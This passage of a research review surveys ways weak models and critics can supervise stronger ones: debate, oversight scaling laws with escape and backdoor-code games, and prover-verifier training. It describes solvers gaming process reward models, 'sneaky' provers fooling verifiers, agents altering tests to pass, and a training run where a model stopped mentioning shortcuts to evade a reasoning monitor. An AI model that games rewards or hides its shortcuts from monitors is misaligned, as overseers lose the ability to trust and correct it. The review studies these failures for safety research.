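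Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model on the critiques, using a method called on-policy critique distillation (OPCD). In each round:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, and the weak model critiques each one.
2. The strong model revises each answer using the critique.
3. A critique stays in the training data only if the revised answer is right and a separate check rates the critique as relevant and useful.
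4. Training adjusts the strong model so that, without seeing the critique, it gives each next word about the same probability as it would have given with the critique in view.

The model is its own teacher here, and the critique is the only difference between teacher and student. On IFEval, Phi-4's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%, and it held most of that gain to the end of training. On 121 held-out GPQA questions, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds but had fallen to 39.3% after ten, a net gain of about one question.

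The filter in step 3 needs known answers, as do the filters used to train critics. Those answers could also be used to train the strong model directly, by rewarding it when it is right. The published results compare OPCD only with the untrained model, so they don't show what the weak critic added. *Woodpecker Distillation* (2026) also needs known answers, because it uses a weak model to alter one point in a strong model's reasoning and judges the alteration by whether the strong model then reaches the right answer.

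### A strong critic with a weak judge

Another option is to have a strong model write the critique and a weak model decide whether to believe it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposes an answer and argues for it. The same model then acts as critic and may agree or disagree with the answer. A weaker model judges whether the answer is right. In most earlier debate experiments, at least one side had to defend an assigned position, even a false one.

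The comparison is with consultancy, in which the judge hears only the proposer. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. Each model's solve rate is how often it solves the problems alone.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Strong model's solve rate (%) | Judge's solve rate (%) | Change in judge's macro-F1 with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
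| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5 | 12.5 | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5 | 28.8 | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7 | 65.2 | +14.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B | Code | 67.7 | 59.0 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was 7.3 points. Where the critic helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. Their false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points. (Here a false positive is an accepted wrong answer, the reverse of Naik and colleagues' usage.)

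The gap in solving ability doesn't explain which pairs benefited, since the smaller Qwen pair had a wider gap than the larger one. Elasky and colleagues propose that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held for the three pairs that improved and failed for the other two. In a sample of correct verdicts by GPT-OSS-20B, the judge had done its own checking in 82% of cases under consultancy but in only 31% once a critic took part. With only five pairs, this explanation is plausible but not established.

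Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. For the pairs that improved, removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. This is encouraging for structured critiques, which, like the opening statement, give the supervisor a single written objection to check.

However, the judges that improved ended up within three points of the critic's macro-F1. A supervisor who trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly and done about as well. The judge is needed when the critic might be wrong on purpose, but this experiment didn't include a dishonest critic. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) raises the same problem for theories of debate, which usually assume that one of the strong models argues for the truth. Oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the strong models can be trusted.

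### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied opponents that do try to win. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which is usually the weaker model, and a Houdini, which tries to escape detection. Each model gets an Elo rating in each role, as in chess. If the ratings are E_G and E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

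p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A Guard rated 200 points lower than the Houdini wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%. The researchers then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers. In principle a rating stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises with general ability, and flattens again once the model plays perfectly. How quickly oversight fails depends on whether the Guard's rating or the Houdini's rises more steeply.

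They estimated the Guard's chance of success against a Houdini 400 points higher in general ability:

- **Debate, 51.7%.** A judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- **Mafia, 13.5%.** Five villagers try to identify the player who is secretly eliminating them.
- **Backdoor Code, 10.0%.** A monitor inspects a program for a hidden malicious change.
- **Wargames, 9.4%.** A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story.

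Debate looks far better than the others partly because a judge could succeed 50% of the time by tossing a coin. The more useful finding is that stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no more persuasive.

Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to critique, because the monitor has to find a flaw in a piece of work. Houdinis' ratings rose faster with general ability than monitors' did, because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect. Even the strongest Houdinis barely won half their games against the weakest monitors. The 10.0% therefore seems to depend on extending the fitted lines beyond the models tested.

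These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller gaps in ability make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If three independent stages each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is only 51%. Engels and colleagues found that more stages help when the Guard has the advantage at equal ability, and that a single stage is best when the Houdini has it. They also caution that the games are simplified, that the Houdinis deceived only because they were prompted to, and that mistakes at different stages may not be independent.

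### Gaps in ability and gaps in size

These experiments differ in whether the weaker model was really worse at the task and in what they used known answers for:

| Experiment | Was the supervisor worse at the task? | What known answers were for |
|---|---|---|
| Naik and colleagues | Not measured; the judges differ in size | Scoring, and choosing the prompts and voting rule |
| Jin and colleagues | Yes on AIME (40.0% against 71.7%); not reported on the other tests | Scoring, and filtering the training critiques |
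| Elasky and colleagues | Yes, in all five pairs | Scoring |
| Engels and colleagues | Weaker in general ability; skill in each game fitted separately | Deciding who won, except in Wargames, where a model decided |
| Zhou and colleagues | Measured for every model; some pairs had a weaker verifier | Scoring |

The strongest evidence is for a weak judge assisted by a strong critic. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet it judged answers much better with a critic's help. There is much less evidence that a weak critic working alone can supervise a stronger solver. Where researchers measured a real gap in ability, the critic either helped little, as on AIME, or missed most of the stronger solver's mistakes.

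Elasky and colleagues recommend relying on a critic only after checking that it classifies answers better than the judge does on the same kind of task. This check requires similar tasks with known answers. These are easy to build for code and puzzles, but a supervisor of research plans would probably have to use tasks that are easier than the real ones.

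## What happens when a solver is trained to satisfy the critic?

The deceptive players in Engels and colleagues' games tried to escape detection because the researchers prompted them to. Training can have a similar effect without such a prompt. If developers use a critic's approval as the solver's reward, the solver becomes more likely to write whatever the critic approves. It can earn more approval by reasoning better or by writing steps whose errors the critic misses.

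Developers have a good reason to reward a solver's intermediate steps, because an evaluator that ignores them can't tell a careful derivation from a lucky guess with invented reasoning, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out. But the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that rewarding steps for looking plausible may teach a solver to sound correct while it becomes less reliable.

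A high ProcessBench score doesn't rule this out, because the solvers that wrote those traces never trained against the critic. Here is an invented example. At first, 60% of a solver's traces are sound, 39% contain ordinary errors, and 1% contain a rare kind of error that the critic never notices. The critic accepts 95% of the sound traces and 10% of those with ordinary errors. Suppose each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of trace by its acceptance rate, and the shares are then rescaled to add up to 100%:

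| Rounds of training | Sound (%) | Ordinary error (%) | Unnoticed error (%) | Accepted by the critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 39.0 | 1.0 | 61.9 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 89.7 |
| 10 | 97.3 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 95.1 |
| 50 | 82.2 | 0.0 | 17.8 | 95.9 |
| 100 | 26.2 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 98.7 |

The solver improves a lot in the first ten rounds. After that, the error the critic misses becomes dominant, even as the critic's approval keeps rising. The error spreads because the critic rejects 5% of sound traces but none that contain this error, so false alarms do harm here too. Real training is messier, and a solver may also find kinds of error it never made before.

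### Step-level rewards that solvers exploited

In *Stop Summation* (2025), Cheng, Qiao and colleagues saw this pattern of improvement followed by collapse. They trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used its scores to reward solvers. The PRM scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, good for an open PRM at the time.

Reinforcement learning usually adds up the rewards for all the steps. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, training collapsed after 25 updates. The solver learned to write general thoughts about how to approach a problem, which the process reward model (PRM) scored highly, instead of solving it. They then scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step, so extra high-scoring steps did not raise the reward. The solver's average on five mathematics tests rose from 39.5% to 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% it reached when rewarded for right answers.

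However, these figures come from the best version saved during training. After about 270 updates the solver was exploiting the PRM anyway, and this also happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone. Some solvers eventually wrote only "Thank you" or nothing. The PRM gave such responses high scores because its score for a step doesn't depend on whether anything follows.

Supplying known answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of that further gain came from one test, AMC 2023. Without that test, the gain is 0.6 points. For two other base models, the gains were 2 and 3 points. The known answers probably helped more by preventing collapse than by teaching the solver.

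Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, used critics that judge each step in words. Solvers exploited them in three ways:

- They added an unrelated problem that they had already solved. The critic judged that one and gave full marks, while accuracy on tests fell almost to zero.
- They split simple operations into many tiny steps when the reward included the share of steps judged right.
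- They put the whole solution into one step when the reward for each step shrank as the number of steps grew.

The reward encouraged the solver to split correct steps into smaller ones. It was 0.4 · (k/n) + 0.6 · y, where the critic accepts k of n steps and y is 1 if it accepts the whole solution and 0 otherwise. A rejected solution with three right steps out of five gets 0.24. If the solver splits those three steps into sixteen and leaves the two wrong steps unchanged, sixteen of eighteen steps are right and the reward rises to about 0.36.

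Training stayed stable with strict format rules and a reward based only on the critic's overall verdict. The solver averaged 47.4% on six tests, compared with 43.9% when it was rewarded for right answers. So a fallible critic can be a useful source of reward, at least over a run of that length. Rahman and colleagues also compared a critic that explains its judgements with one that only labels steps. The explaining critic scored lower on ProcessBench (65.7 against 67.5) but produced the better solver (47.4% against 44.1%). This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a benchmark of ordinary traces is a poor way to choose a critic for training.

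### Training the critic against a deceptive solver

If solvers will find a critic's weaknesses, one response is to find them first and retrain the critic. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. Their verifier is a small critic that gives a whole solution one score without commenting on its steps, and their prover is a much larger solver.

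Kirchner and colleagues wanted the prover and verifier to have two properties. Completeness means that the prover's solutions are right and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Soundness is a much stricter requirement than accuracy on a benchmark, because it covers solutions written to deceive. They could test it only approximately, by training provers to attack the verifier.

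Each round of the game works like this:

1. The researchers train the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the original model and from provers in earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover in two roles, which a prompt assigns. In the helpful role it earns reward for right solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong ones.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, and both models start the next round from their original state.

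Over successive rounds, deceptive provers needed more training to fool the verifier. But training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

Contractors then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When training rewarded only right answers, the solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. With the game, their speed and accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions improved from round to round. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, although the prover solved many more problems than that model. It still solved fewer than the prover trained only for right answers, a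 gap called the "legibility tax".

The contractors got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as the rounds went on. Kirchner and colleagues call this part of the study potentially flawed, but the result is plausible. It is also a little worrying, because it means errors chosen to fool a small model also fooled people. Such a prover could help make hard test cases for critics.

The game needs problems with known answers, because the prover has to be told which of its solutions were wrong. The contractors could presumably also have solved most of these problems with more time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training can make solutions clear than that it can make them safe to trust when they are beyond the reviewer's ability.

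### Checking the critique as well as the proof

Proofs have no final answer to compare, so a solver that learns to write them needs a critic of some kind. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to list the flaws in a proof and score it 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). Mathematical experts scored the first set of proofs. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier earns

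R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

As with any reward based only on the verdict, a verifier that gives a bad proof 0 because of a flaw it made up earns full marks. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's critiques, and trained a second model to judge whether the flaws in a critique are real and justify the score. They call this meta-verification. The verifier's reward became R_score × R_meta, where R_meta is the second model's grade, so an invented flaw now earns little or nothing. (A further factor checks the format.)

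A false reason in a critique does more damage when a solver acts on it than when a program uses only the score. On the marble problem, a verifier that rejects the solution because "66 ÷ 1.8 is wrong" gives the right score, but a solver that follows the critique will redo the correct division and leave the error in step 0.

With the second check, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the verifier was trained to satisfy the meta-verifier, which also measured this quality. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the verifier learning to get higher ratings without writing better critiques.

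The solver then trained against the verifier. Shao and colleagues had noticed that a solver asked to assess its own proof tends to call it correct even when the verifier easily finds flaws. They made it write a self-assessment after each proof, and rewarded both parts:

R = 0.76 · (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 · (R_score × R_meta for the self-assessment).

Here R_score compares the solver's score for its own proof with the verifier's. Some cases, assuming that R_meta is 1 whenever the two scores agree:

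| Proof | Verifier's score | Solver's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor gap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Fatal flaw | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Fatal flaw that the verifier misses | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fatal flaw that the verifier misses | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

Admitting a flaw raises the solver's reward when the verifier detects the flaw, but lowers it by 0.24 when the verifier misses it. The solver therefore has an incentive to be honest only about errors the verifier can find.

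Shao and colleagues retrained the verifier on new proofs so that it could keep up with the solver. They generated many critiques of each proof and checked the reported flaws by meta-verification. If enough critiques with the lowest score were confirmed, the proof got that score. If no reported flaw was confirmed, the proof was labelled 1. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they don't give a figure.

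Repeating the critique helps catch flaws that the verifier sometimes notices. If each of 64 independent critiques has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, all of them miss it only 4% of the time. If the chance is 1%, they all miss it 53% of the time. A flaw that the verifier never notices always gets through. When every critique misses a flaw, the procedure labels the proof as perfect and trains the verifier to accept it.

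Human experts graded the solver's competition proofs, and their grades are the best evidence that it learned to write correct proofs and not just to satisfy the verifier. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a long search that generated and checked many proofs per problem. With the same kind of search, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 of its own checks, and where it failed, it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs. These results are strong evidence that training against a critic can work on problems of this difficulty.

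Shao and colleagues also report that their solver beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems. That comparison deserves much less weight because they judged the answers with their own verifier, and only their solver had trained against it. They don't report results for a solver trained without meta-verification, so it is unknown how much meta-verification contributed to the competition results.

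### Holding out a second critic

A developer can also keep one judge out of the reward and check whether its scores diverge from the reward. Cheng and colleagues did something like this when they recorded the solver's share of right answers without rewarding it. The collapse was easy to see because right answers fell sharply while the PRM's rewards rose. On tasks without known answers, a second critic or occasional expert grading would have to provide this check. A second critic that misses the same errors as the first would not reveal a collapse.

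The closest method I know of is in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), which concerns reward models for human preferences in general, not critics of reasoning steps. One model searches for responses that a fixed reward model overrates, and an "auditor" learns to recognise them from the reward model's internal activations. During the main training, the auditor withholds reward from suspect responses. This may well block known exploits, but once the auditor affects the reward, the solver is trained against it too, and the developer needs another judge to check whether the auditor still works.

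Cheng et al. and Rahman et al. both recommend updating the critic along with the solver. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a method that does this for agents, using criteria for each step that change as the agent learns. Updating helps only if the new labels are better than the old critic's judgement, so it still requires known answers, experts or a much more thorough check.

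### When the reward depends on private reasoning

So far the solver has submitted a solution for judgement, but developers also read a model's private reasoning to find out what it is doing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes what happened in a training run where this reasoning affected the reward. It was a small existing run and not part of any production model.

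During training, terms related to reward hacking, or taking shortcuts to raise the reward, became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. In that case, a careful reader could still have found most of the shortcuts, but a monitor that searched for telltale words would have reported a large improvement.

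In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the reward, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The model therefore probably stopped mentioning shortcuts in the other run because its reasoning affected the reward, though this is only one pair of runs.

The lesson applies only partly to critique of a submitted solution, because a proof has to contain its own argument. If a solver hides a flaw by leaving out a step, a good critic can object to the gap without seeing the solver's private reasoning. Private reasoning, by contrast, is useful because it may reveal things the model doesn't need to include in its solution, so penalising what it reveals gives the model an incentive to stop revealing it.

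An agent's trace is closer to the Gemini case. If an agent alters a test so that its program passes, it can leave the change out of its written steps, which only report what it did. A critic that penalises admissions in the report would teach the agent to leave such changes out, whereas one that inspects the changed files would not depend on the agent's honesty.

For mathematics, it seems sensible to let the solver think in private without penalty and apply the critic's reward only to the solution it submits. Kirchner and colleagues similarly suggest separating a model's reasoning from its proof of correctness to reduce the legibility tax. This separation may not fully protect the private reasoning, because the same model writes both, and training it to present a flawless solution could also change how it thinks beforehand.
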